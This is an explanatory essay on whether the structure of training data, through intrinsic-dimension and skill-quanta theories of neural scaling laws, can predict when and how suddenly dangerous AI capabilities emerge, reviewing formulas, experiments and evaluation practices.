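# Can the structure of training data predict which dangerous AI capabilities scale smoothly?

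## What is being predicted, and from what?

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a language model's average error to the model's size, the amount of text it learns from and the computing power used to train it. The error falls along a smooth curve as these quantities grow by many orders of magnitude. Some individual abilities also improve a little with every increase in scale, but others stay near zero for a long stretch and then rise quickly.

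The difference matters most for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help cause severe harm, such as skill at cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Testers can track an ability that improves gradually, but they get much less warning of one that appears between one model and the next. Several theories trace scaling laws to the structure of the training data, which raises the question of whether that structure could also be used to predict which dangerous capabilities will grow gradually.

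### Loss, tokens and compute

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network, often billions of them) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. This is about 0.69 if the probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The loss in a scaling law is the average of these values over a large body of text.

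The parameter count N and the number of training tokens D describe the size of a training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual estimate of the compute a run uses. Passing one token through the network takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find the corrections to the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP).

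### The standard law

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and compute, each taken separately, provided that the other two did not limit performance. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. They also concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models and comparatively little on more text, and for two years the field did so.

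Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. As a test they built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, against 60.0% for Gopher. Both laws are history by now, but the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues popularised is still the most widely used:

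$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

The term with N is the loss added by limited model size, and the term with D is the loss added by limited training data. E is the minimum loss, which remains because language itself is unpredictable, since a human writer could often have continued a sentence in several ways. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that nobody can tell how much of a model's loss on a given word is avoidable error and how much comes from this unpredictability without also asking humans to predict the word.

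The powers a and b are the scaling exponents, which set how fast each penalty shrinks with scale. A and B are coefficients, which move a curve up or down without changing its exponent. Exponents and coefficients are easy to confuse because a dataset that improves either one will lower the loss. But a smaller coefficient has the same effect as multiplying scale by a fixed factor at every size, whereas the benefit of a larger exponent grows with scale.

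For numbers, the best source is a correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the Chinchilla data from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their own fit was

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

For a model of Chinchilla's size, trained with some 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP of compute, the formula gives a loss of about 1.974. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens quadruples the compute and lowers the loss to about 1.940. The typical probability on the correct next token (the geometric mean) rises from 13.9% to 14.4%. The part of the loss above the floor shrinks by about a fifth, and because the exponent is small, halving it would take nearly 50 times the original compute.

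These figures show the approximate size of the effect and should not be read as forecasts accurate to three decimals. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for the floor alone, about as large as the gain from doubling. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) adds that the formula often fits measured losses markedly worse than other methods do. The law also describes only well-run training. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied training settings, such as the learning rate, on models of 4 to 268 million parameters. They could see no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256.

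### A smooth average with uneven parts

Suppose that predicting one in every million training tokens requires adding three-digit numbers. A model that goes from almost always getting those tokens wrong to always getting them right might cut its loss on each by 5. Its average loss would fall by 0.000005, several thousand times less than the change in the doubling example. The model could therefore gain the whole ability suddenly without a visible change in the loss curve.

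Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, made this point with a comparison to weather, in which single days vary far more than seasonal averages. One of their examples was addition in the GPT-3 family, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. No model under 6 billion parameters got even 1% of three-digit sums right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

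Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and they argued that nobody could have predicted it by extending the curve from the smaller models. Current models do far harder mathematics than this, and some researchers attribute many of the jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, states that researchers still cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge.

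*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 standard tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. The other 28 included "breakthrough" tasks, which fit the emergent pattern, as well as tasks where scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale or went up and down. Whether a task scaled predictably also depended on the set-up. Scores on one test of common-sense questions moved erratically in one study but followed a clean scaling law in another, which used the same training text but differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

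The loss is still useful for predicting abilities. Lourie, Cho and colleagues build their method on a 2025 finding that models with the same loss have much the same capabilities, as long as the training data stay fixed. But researchers have to measure how the loss corresponds to an ability before they can use it to predict that ability, and they can't do this for an ability that no model yet has. Some of the missing information may be in the losses on single tokens, which are lost in the average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts scores on 66 tasks from these token-level losses, with 44% lower error than the usual curves based on average loss.

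### How sudden is sudden?

A definition needs numbers. Take the scale at which models succeed on 10% of attempts at a task, and the scale at which they succeed on 90%, and divide the larger by the smaller. If the resulting multiple is small the gain is sudden, and if it is large the gain is smooth. (On a multiple-choice test, where guessing alone may score 25%, "success" has to mean the share of the distance from chance to a perfect score.)

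No natural boundary separates sudden from smooth scaling, but for training compute it is reasonable to call a multiple under 10 sudden and one over 100 smooth, with a grey area between. The difference matters because larger multiples take longer to reach. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months and a hundredfold increase nearly three years.

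Three-digit addition, probably the best-known sudden gain, is a borderline case by this standard. Accuracy rose from 8% to 80% with about 13 times the parameters and, by Wei and colleagues' figures, about 13 times the compute. If accuracy follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of scale, going from 10% to 90% would take about a 20-fold increase. The rise may have been much steeper, because GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020), and a near-vertical jump somewhere in that gap would fit the same two points. Distinguishing a gradual rise from a sudden jump requires several models within the rise, and developers rarely train large models at such close intervals.

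### Three targets

"Predicting capabilities from data" can mean at least three things, and success at one carries over to the others less than one might hope.

Some theories derive the **exponent of the overall loss**, which describes how fast the average error will fall, from a measurable property of the text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) attempts this by tying the exponent for data to two statistical properties of natural language.

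The **arrival scale of one capability** is the amount of data, parameters or compute at which models first learn it. This scale can differ between model families. Wei and colleagues report that on one arithmetic benchmark, GPT-3 models rose above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³, five times as much. They expected better data to lower the arrival scale.

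One cautionary example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times the compute, and it succeeded.

Whether a model acquires an ability also depends partly on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports on small models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten copies at each size that had different random starting values. It builds on earlier evidence that, at a fixed size, some copies reliably solve a task while others fail entirely, and that the share of successful copies grows with size. For abilities like these, a theory could at most predict the probability that a model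 has acquired them at each scale.

**The shape of the rise** is the factor by which scale must grow to take a capability from 10% to 90% success. Of two capabilities that arrive at the same scale, one may go from rare success to near-certainty within a single model generation while the other takes several.

Theorists have pursued the exponent more than the other two targets, but it is the least useful of the three for safety. It does matter indirectly. Ganguli and colleagues argue that predictable loss makes large training runs a safer investment, and so speeds up development. But a developer deciding whether the next model needs stronger safeguards wants to know whether it will have a particular dangerous ability, and one deciding how often to test wants to know how fast that ability could go from negligible to reliable. These are questions about arrival and shape, which developers could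 not answer from the exponent even if they knew its exact value.

### What counts as dangerous, and how developers test for it

Lists of dangerous capabilities overlap a good deal. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of safety tests, covers cybersecurity, biological security, chemical security and self-proliferation (roughly, a model's ability to spread and sustain copies of itself). It includes domains where misuse could be catastrophic, where there is a clear ethical line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and where future models could realistically acquire the ability through further scaling or specialised training.

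Within a domain, definitions usually describe a complete task. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines an autonomous cyberattack as one in which the model goes from analysing a vulnerability to producing a working exploit on its own. A company safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets its biological threshold at enabling someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon.

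That company tests in two stages. Preliminary evaluations use public benchmarks, such as WMDP-Bio for biology and Cybench for hacking. In-depth evaluations are more realistic. Testers see whether the model can break into sample secured targets in a safe environment, or compare its answers about biological weapons development with those of experts. The assessment criticises the framework for attaching no specific numbers to these tests. This is a serious gap for prediction, because there can't be a 10% or a 90% point without a set score.

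The tests closest to real harm are also the slowest. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising plans for biological attacks, which were then scored. All that work yields one point on a curve, and CSET doubts it would be straightforward to find a continuous measure that takes less effort and could replace it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. The standard scaling law also doesn't cover post-training, which is all the training after the next-token stage, or extra computation at the time of use, and the report notes that recent gains have come increasingly from both.

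### Two families of theory

One family of explanations holds that training data vary in far fewer independent directions than their raw form suggests, and that the number of these directions, called the intrinsic dimension, sets how fast the loss falls with scale. The other holds that a very large number of separate skills help a model predict text, and that larger models learn more of the rare ones, which together account for a large share of the possible reduction in loss. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a well-known version of the second.

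Both families are meant to explain the exponent, but they differ in what else they could explain. A list of skills at least has separate entries for hacking and virology. An intrinsic dimension is a single number for a whole body of data, and it is hard to see at first how it could distinguish either skill from the rest.

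## How could the dimension of the data set a scaling exponent?

A photograph of a clock may have a million pixels, but if only the minute hand moves, one number (the angle of the hand) determines the whole picture. All the possible photographs then lie along a curve in a space with a million axes, and their intrinsic dimension, written d, is 1. Mathematicians call such a curve, or its equivalent in more dimensions, a manifold. Text varies in ways that nobody can list so neatly, but the theory assumes only that a trained network arranges its inputs on a manifold of this kind, by keeping the features that matter for its task and discarding the rest.

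*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives a scaling exponent from this idea. It treats learning as approximating how the correct output varies over the manifold, which a model with more parameters can do in finer detail.

### Where the 4 comes from

Suppose the inputs are points in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and f is the correct output at each point. A crude model divides the cube into small cubes of width s and gives one constant answer in each. It needs one parameter for each of the s⁻ᵈ small cubes, so halving s multiplies the number of parameters by 2ᵈ. That is a factor of 4 in two dimensions and about 1,000 in ten.

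The loss depends on the width s of these regions. If f has limited steepness, it can change by at most an amount proportional to s across a cube, so the squared error is proportional to s². With N parameters, s is N^(−1/d), so the loss falls as N^(−2/d).

Networks built from ReLU units, a simple and common type, can do better. They compute functions made of tilted flat pieces, and a tilted piece can match the slope of f as well as its value. The remaining error comes from the curvature of f and shrinks as s². Squaring it gives s⁴, and so

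$$L \propto N^{-4/d}$$

The 4 is the product of two 2s, one from the linear pieces and one from the squaring. The 4 also applies to the loss that language models use, because near its minimum that loss rises with the square of the error in the predicted probabilities. Sharma and Kaplan tested the effect of squaring by training networks on losses that raised the error to a power p instead, and the exponent followed 2p/d.

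Other theorists get 2/d because they assume less about f. If they assume only that its steepness is limited, f may have kinks everywhere. Tilted pieces then have no guaranteed advantage over constant ones, so the calculation for constant pieces still applies. Miñoza, Legara and Monterola (2026), in *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning*, attribute the disagreement to this difference in assumptions.

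With an exponent of 4/d, halving the loss above its floor takes 2^(d/4) times as many parameters, which is 4 times as many at d = 8 and about 1,000 times as many at d = 40. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076 for language models, which implies a dimension of about 53 and a 9,000-fold increase in parameters for each halving.

Such a high dimension would also explain why scaling laws hold over so many orders of magnitude. Doubling the model's resolution takes an enormous increase in size, so a law that holds over a few doublings covers a huge range of model sizes. If the dimension depends mainly on the data and the task, it makes sense that different network designs often have similar exponents.

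### Measuring the dimension

Testing the theory requires estimating d without using the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan fed many inputs to a trained network and recorded the activations of its final hidden layer, which form a long list of numbers for each input. They treated each list as a point in space and estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points.

The dimension d of the data can be estimated from the distribution of a ratio, each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by its distance to its nearest. In a d-dimensional space, the share of points with a ratio above μ is μ⁻ᵈ. On a line, half of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions only about one in a thousand do, because a ball of twice the radius has about 1,000 times the volume and almost certainly contains other points.

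This is the two-nearest-neighbours method. A related one, maximum-likelihood estimation, uses the distances to more neighbours. On artificial data of known dimension, Sharma and Kaplan found the two-neighbour method quite reliable up to about 20 dimensions. Above that, both methods tended to underestimate the dimension.

### Tests on artificial data, images and text

In the cleanest test, a teacher network with random parameters computes a function of 2 to 19 inputs, and student networks of various sizes learn to imitate it from an unlimited supply of examples. The number of inputs controls the dimension. Sharma and Kaplan fitted an exponent for each number of inputs and measured the dimension d in the trained students. The exponents matched 4/d closely, and the measured dimension differed by only about 10% between the smallest and largest students.

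They also built teachers that added functions of separate inputs. With one function of three inputs and another of six, the measured dimension was roughly the sum of the two, but the loss fell at about the rate for the six-input function alone. A student can devote a separate part of its network to each function, and the function whose loss falls more slowly then determines the exponent. The exponent is therefore at least 4/d, and it can be larger than the total dimension suggests when the data have a simple internal structure.

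Results on images were mixed. A small network matched 4/d quite well on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. But even the smallest versions of the network had a gap between training and test error, which the theory does not cover. Trends on three other image sets were less clear. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) confirmed the 4/d relation for teachers and students but also found it "less clear" on standard image sets.

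The prediction was far off for language. Sharma and Kaplan took the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, and measured the activations for the last token of 10,000 separate texts. The measured dimension was above 90, whereas the exponent implies 53. This result is consistent with 4/d as a minimum for the exponent, but so is any dimension above 53, and the estimators are unreliable in this range. The first attention layer gave values of 50 to 80, a range that includes 53, but Sharma and Kaplan did not count this as a match because only the final layer captures the prediction for a single token.

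When they measured the 1,024 tokens of a single passage, the dimension was only about 7. They concluded that one number may not describe the manifold of text well. If they are right, we can infer little about any particular part of a corpus from the dimension of the whole.

### Two regimes and a spectrum

Bahri and colleagues showed that the dimension of the data affects the exponent only in some conditions. When a small model trains on far more data than it needs, its loss approaches a limit set by its size, and the remaining gap comes from chance differences between training samples. The variance of these differences falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data, and so does the gap, so the exponent is 1 whatever the data look like. They call this regime variance-limited, and they measured exponents close to 1 across a variety of datasets and network designs.

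In the resolution-limited regime, the quantity that grows is also the one that limits performance, and the exponent is proportional to 1/d, where d is the dimension of the data. Adding data has much the same effect as adding parameters, because the typical distance from a new input to the nearest training example falls as D^(−1/d), where D is the number of examples. Bahri and colleagues consider this regime closer to how people train networks in practice.

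They also derived the resolution-limited exponent using kernels. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and under certain conditions a very wide network behaves like a linear model with a fixed kernel. Mathematicians can break a kernel down into independent patterns and rank them by how much of the variation each accounts for. These ranked amounts are called the spectrum. If the amount for the i-th pattern is i^(−(1+α)), a model that has learned the first n patterns still misses the sum of the rest, which is proportional to n^(−α), so the spectrum determines the exponent of the loss.

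The dimension of the data limits how slowly the spectrum of a smooth kernel can fall. In d dimensions, the number of distinct waves up to a given frequency grows as the d-th power of that frequency. Higher-dimensional data therefore has more waves at each level of detail, so the spectrum falls more slowly and α is smaller. For a kernel that can be differentiated t times, α is at least t/d, and Bahri and colleagues expect it to equal that minimum for typical kernels.

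Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, started with a power-law spectrum, generated artificial data from it, and estimated the data's dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. The dimension was inversely proportional to α, as the geometric argument requires, but their fitted curves correspond to 12/α rather than 4/α. They expect the constant to vary with the details of the manifold. The total number of features did not affect the dimension, but it determined the scale at which the power law ended. On this account, the dimension summarises how slowly importance declines along a very long list of features, which makes the theory more similar to its rival, which is based on a long list of skills.

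Bahri and colleagues also took CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and merged the classes into broader categories. Performance changed with the number of categories, but the exponent for data did not. Adding random noise to the images of CIFAR-10, however, changed the exponent strongly. The exponent seems to depend far more on the inputs than on the categories the network must assign to them. If that holds for text, an easy and a hard question about the same material could share an exponent and differ only in their coefficients.

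### Three text corpora

Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, proved error bounds for transformers, the design behind most language models. They assumed only that the target function has limited steepness, which gives an exponent of 2/d for model size, where d is the dimension of the data. To find the exponent for the number of examples, D, they balanced two errors. One falls with model size, N, as N^(−2/d), and the other, from having too few examples to determine the parameters, grows as N/D. Choosing the best N for each D gives an exponent of 2/(2 + d).

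They then trained models of 125 million parameters on three corpora: OpenWebText (web pages), code in the database language SQL, and TinyStories (simple machine-written children's stories). They varied the amount of data over three orders of magnitude. The measured exponents all lay between 0.10 and 0.15. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured values and were generally too high. For OpenWebText, an estimated dimension of 15.56 gives a predicted exponent of 0.114.

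This is the best quantitative agreement so far for language, but the test is not demanding, because the measured exponents are so close together that guessing 0.125 for every corpus would have been within 0.025 of all three. Small errors in the exponent also matter, since halving the loss takes about 320 times as much data at an exponent of 0.12 and about 1,000 times as much at 0.10. The order of the corpora is better evidence, since TinyStories had the lowest estimated dimension and, as predicted, the largest exponent.

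The predictions fit less well for model size. Havrilla and Liao describe theirs as too low, but their estimated dimension of 15.56 gives an exponent of 0.129 under the 2/d rule, well above the 0.076 measured for GPT-2. Sharma and Kaplan's estimated dimension of 90 gives 0.044 under the 4/d rule, below the measured value. The two dimension estimates differ by a factor of about six, although both come from the final layers of models of similar size and from similar web text. The teams used different estimators. Havrilla and Liao also took 32 tokens from each document, while Sharma and Kaplan took one, which may matter if tokens from the same passage lie on a manifold of only 7 dimensions.

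Havrilla and Liao's formulas can be checked without estimating the data's dimension. If both hold, the exponent for data must be smaller than the exponent for parameters. For GPT-2, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.070, but the measured value is 0.095, which is larger than the parameter exponent of 0.076. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit to the Chinchilla data also conflicts with the formulas. Its parameter exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.258, but the fitted value is 0.366. Sharma and Kaplan had already noticed that data exponents tend to be slightly larger than parameter exponents, contrary to classical expectations.

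*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) extends the theory to models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Measured and theoretical exponents on three corpora were "of comparable magnitude", but the theoretical values covered a range of assumptions about how smooth the target function is, which makes agreement easier. Zoubeirou a Mayaki calls the measured dimension a coarse proxy for the data's complexity.

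### Inferring the dimension from the exponent

Some later researchers calculate the dimension from the exponent instead of measuring it. Using d = 2/α, Miñoza and colleagues get a dimension for language of 26.3 from Kaplan and colleagues' exponent and 5.7 from Hoffmann and colleagues'. They get 8.3 for video and 5.3 for mathematics. They call these order-of-magnitude estimates and blame the 26.3 on large models trained with too little data.

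Numbers obtained in this way cannot support the theory, because they would fit it whatever the exponent was. They also show how much an exponent depends on things other than the data. The implied dimension fell by four-fifths between 2020 and 2022 because researchers changed how they trained the models and which formula they fitted, not because human language changed. Hoffmann and colleagues' law includes a floor, which Kaplan and colleagues' law lacks.

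### What the theory implies for a single capability

To apply the argument to one capability, we must also assume that the capability depends on its own part of the manifold, with its own local dimension. The teachers with separate functions are a small-scale example. Performance on each part would then follow its own power law, improving quickly where the local dimension is low and slowly where it is high, so every capability would improve smoothly by default.

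How smoothly an ability improves with scale depends on the dimension d. When success rises from 10% to 90%, failures fall ninefold, from 90% to 10%. If the failure rate follows the same power law as the loss, as it roughly did on CIFAR-10, this drop takes 9^(d/4) times the parameters. At d = 8, that is 81 times the parameters and, if the training text grows in proportion, about 6,600 times the compute. Only an ability with a local dimension of about 2 or less would improve this much within a tenfold increase in compute and so count as sudden.

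In this picture, the model's error keeps shrinking as scale increases, and there is no point at which the model acquires the ability. The scale at which the error becomes small enough for the ability to be useful depends on the coefficient, which the dimension does not determine. The coefficient reflects such things as how steeply the correct output varies, so two abilities with the same dimension could become useful at very different scales.

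Sharma and Kaplan mention one possible exception. A manifold might be shaped like a pancake, with a direction so thin that only very large models can resolve it. Progress could then depend on a feature that smaller models had missed entirely. Sharma and Kaplan did not test this, and a dimension estimate from a small model's activations would probably not reveal a direction the model does not yet represent.

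## How can sudden gains in many skills add up to a smooth curve?

The dimension theory explains a smooth loss curve by assuming that the underlying learning is also smooth. The other family of theories assumes instead that a model either has a skill or lacks it. In these theories, the smooth curve is the sum of a vast number of sudden gains at different scales.

### A learner that only memorises

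In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) looked for the simplest learner whose error falls as a power law. Each example contains one feature, such as a word, and that feature alone determines the correct answer. The learner stores every example, so it fails on any feature it has not seen and answers correctly after seeing that feature once.

If feature i turns up with probability pᵢ, the expected error after n examples is

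$$\sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n$$

Each term is the chance that a feature has not appeared in n examples, multiplied by the chance that it appears in the next one. Features much more common than 1 in n have almost certainly appeared already, so the remaining error comes from the rarer ones.

The shape of the curve therefore depends on the combined probability of the rare features. With 1,000 equally common features, the learner has seen nearly all of them after 10,000 examples, and the error falls exponentially. If the frequencies instead follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do, with pᵢ proportional to i^−(a+1), the error falls only as n^(−a/(a+1)). This distribution is heavy-tailed, so even after many examples, the rare features the learner hasn't seen still make up a substantial share of the total probability.

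Hutter tried this on the first 20,469 words of a book. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at first, but the error later fell faster because a single text contains a limited number of different words. Hutter called the model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning and did not know whether the link between the two exponents would hold outside it. Dębowski (2025) points out in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* that the same construction appeared earlier in information theory, where it describes a text as a series of statements about an endless list of facts.

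### From skills to a power law

Michaud and colleagues extended the idea from memorised features to quanta. A quantum is an indivisible skill or piece of knowledge, such as a fact or a procedure for adding numbers. They assume that networks learn quanta in order of how often each one helps to predict a token, and that these frequencies follow a power law. The k-th most used quantum helps on a random token with probability

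$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(a+1)}}{\zeta(a+1)}$$

where ζ(a+1) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the simplest version, each token depends on a single quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on the token by a fixed amount Δ. A model with the first n quanta still pays Δ on every token that needs a later one. Its loss above the floor E is therefore

$$L - E = \Delta \sum_{k>n} p_k \approx \frac{\Delta}{a\,\zeta(a+1)}\, n^{-a}$$

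The last step replaces the sum with an integral. The tail is very heavy when a is small. At a = 0.083, a value that Michaud and colleagues measured on real models, the thousand most used quanta would account for just under half of all use, and the million most used for about 70%.

To get a scaling law, we need to know how many quanta, n, a model with N parameters can learn. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the loss falls as N^(−a).

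For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns a quantum once it has seen τ examples that use it. A training set of D tokens contains about D × pₖ examples of quantum k, so the last quantum the network learns is the one with about τ examples. n is therefore proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(a+1)), and the loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). The exponent is smaller for data than for parameters because each new quantum is rarer than the last and so takes more text to learn.

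Havrilla and Liao's formulas, which come from the dimension of the data, link the two exponents in the same way, so measuring both exponents cannot show which theory is right. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* derives both theories from one description of the data, based on percolation, the mathematics of how clusters form.

The power law does not depend on every detail. Michaud and colleagues still get an approximate power law, with a small logarithmic correction, if rarer quanta also reduce loss more each time they help. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of examples needed changes the coefficient of the data law but not its exponent. Forecasters therefore cannot infer from the exponent how many examples a skill requires.

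### Five hundred puzzles

To test whether real networks could behave like this, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset with a known list of skills. Every input is a string of zeros and ones. The first 500 digits contain a single 1, and its position determines which of 500 puzzles the network must solve. Each puzzle uses 3 of the other 100 digits, and the network must output whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. It must also learn which 3 digits matter. Using only two of them gives no better accuracy than guessing, so the puzzles suit a theory of all-or-nothing skills.

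They set a to 0.4, which made the most common puzzle about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest. They trained small networks of various sizes on 10,000 to 5 million examples. The average loss followed a power law in parameters, data and training time. But on any single puzzle, networks failed below a rough threshold of scale and succeeded above it.

The exponents did not match the theory exactly. As training time increased, the loss fell with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, because the networks learned rare puzzles faster than expected from their frequency. The results for model size were noisier than those for data, perhaps because a network's random starting values affect which puzzles it learns.

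In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), Nam, Fonseca and colleagues worked out the mathematics of a simplified learner for the same kind of puzzle. The learner's strength at each skill is the product of two adjustable numbers. Growth in either number speeds up growth in the other, so strength stays low at first, then climbs quickly and levels off. After adjusting one constant to match a network trained on a single skill, they predicted roughly when a network trained on five skills would learn each one. The predictions worked when they varied training time, data or model size.

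By their formula, a skill that starts at a thousandth of its full strength takes about 1.9 times as much training time to reach 90% of full strength as to reach 10%. At a fixed model size, that means 1.9 times the compute, far below the tenfold limit for a sudden gain. The multiple is the same for common and rare skills, so in this model rarity delays a skill without making its rise more gradual.

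### Do language models learn in steps?

Nobody designed human language as a list of separate puzzles, so Michaud and colleagues looked for signs of quanta in Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI trained on the same text. They measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for seven models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. They estimated a scaling exponent of 0.083 from the six smallest models and left out the largest, which did not fit the curve.

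A network either solves one of the 500 puzzles or guesses, so its losses on the puzzles cluster around two values, but Pythia's losses on tokens did not cluster this way. Larger Pythia models predicted more tokens almost perfectly, but most of the average loss came from tokens that the model gave a probability of between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000.

Michaud and colleagues also tracked the loss on individual tokens from the smallest model to the largest. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They explain the difference by how many quanta a token depends on, using terms from genetics. The loss on a "monogenic" token, which depends on one quantum, should fall in a single step, while the loss on a "polygenic" token, which depends on many, falls a little as the model learns each one.

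This explanation makes the theory hard to refute because it can attribute a sharp drop in loss to one quantum and a gradual decline to many. Michaud and colleagues say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could have been noise.

The best evidence on this point comes from *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, in which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models in more than 110 runs, with up to 6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token and took the curve's midpoint as the token's learning time. The loss on the same token dropped at a similar time in three runs with different random seeds, which is evidence that noise doesn't explain the drops.

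The drops had much the same shape whether they came early or late, and the learning times had a heavy-tailed distribution. Wang and colleagues used the learning times and one average drop to reconstruct how fast the overall loss fell as training time, data or model size increased. They also found that giving more weight to text with many tokens due to be learned soon made the loss on held-out text fall 11% faster.

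That is good evidence that many separate drops can add up to a power law in real language models, but weaker evidence for quanta. An S-curve has one midpoint, so the fitting procedure assigns every token one main learning event even if several smaller ones contributed. Wang and colleagues recorded when models learned each token, but not how often the text uses the skill behind it.

A smooth loss curve does not prove that learning was gradual. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits the change in a token's loss among different directions of movement in the model's parameters, and finds abrupt changes along individual directions while the token's total loss falls smoothly.

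### Looking for the skills themselves

If quanta exist, their frequencies should follow the power law that the scaling exponent implies. To try to check this, Michaud and colleagues calculated, for each token, the gradient, which is the list of parameter changes that would most quickly improve the prediction. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, since these probably rely on the same part of the model.

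They applied the method to 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model already predicted well. Many of the resulting groups made sense, such as one containing different numbers that each continued a counting sequence.

They then ranked the groups by size. An exponent of 0.083 implies that size falls with rank at a slope of −1.08 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope was −1.24, and Michaud and colleagues estimated an uncertainty of at least 0.2. When they tried the method on the puzzles, where the true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1.

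The result agrees with the theory, but almost any other result would have agreed too. A slope of −1.24 ± 0.2 is consistent with a scaling exponent anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 5 times the parameters if the exponent is 0.44, and more than 30 million times if it is 0.04.

A prediction from text statistics is less accurate. Dębowski uses an estimate of how fast information accumulates in large bodies of text to calculate that the quanta theory should give exponents of 0.25 for parameters and 0.2 for data, both more than twice the values Kaplan and colleagues measured. Dębowski notes that the two sets of figures come from bodies of text of very different sizes, and that measured exponents vary too widely between studies for any such derivation to account for all of them.

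### When would a given skill arrive?

For safety, the most interesting claim in the theory is a brief remark near the end of Michaud and colleagues' paper. They suggest that researchers could forecast a future capability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. They do not work out an example, but the formula follows from their assumptions. If a skill needs τ examples and helps on a share p of tokens, its arrival scale in data is

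$$D_{\text{arrival}} = \frac{\tau}{p}$$

Suppose that a model needs 1,000 examples to learn a skill, and that the skill helps predict one token in a billion. The model would learn it after training on a trillion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that model would have 50 billion parameters and take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

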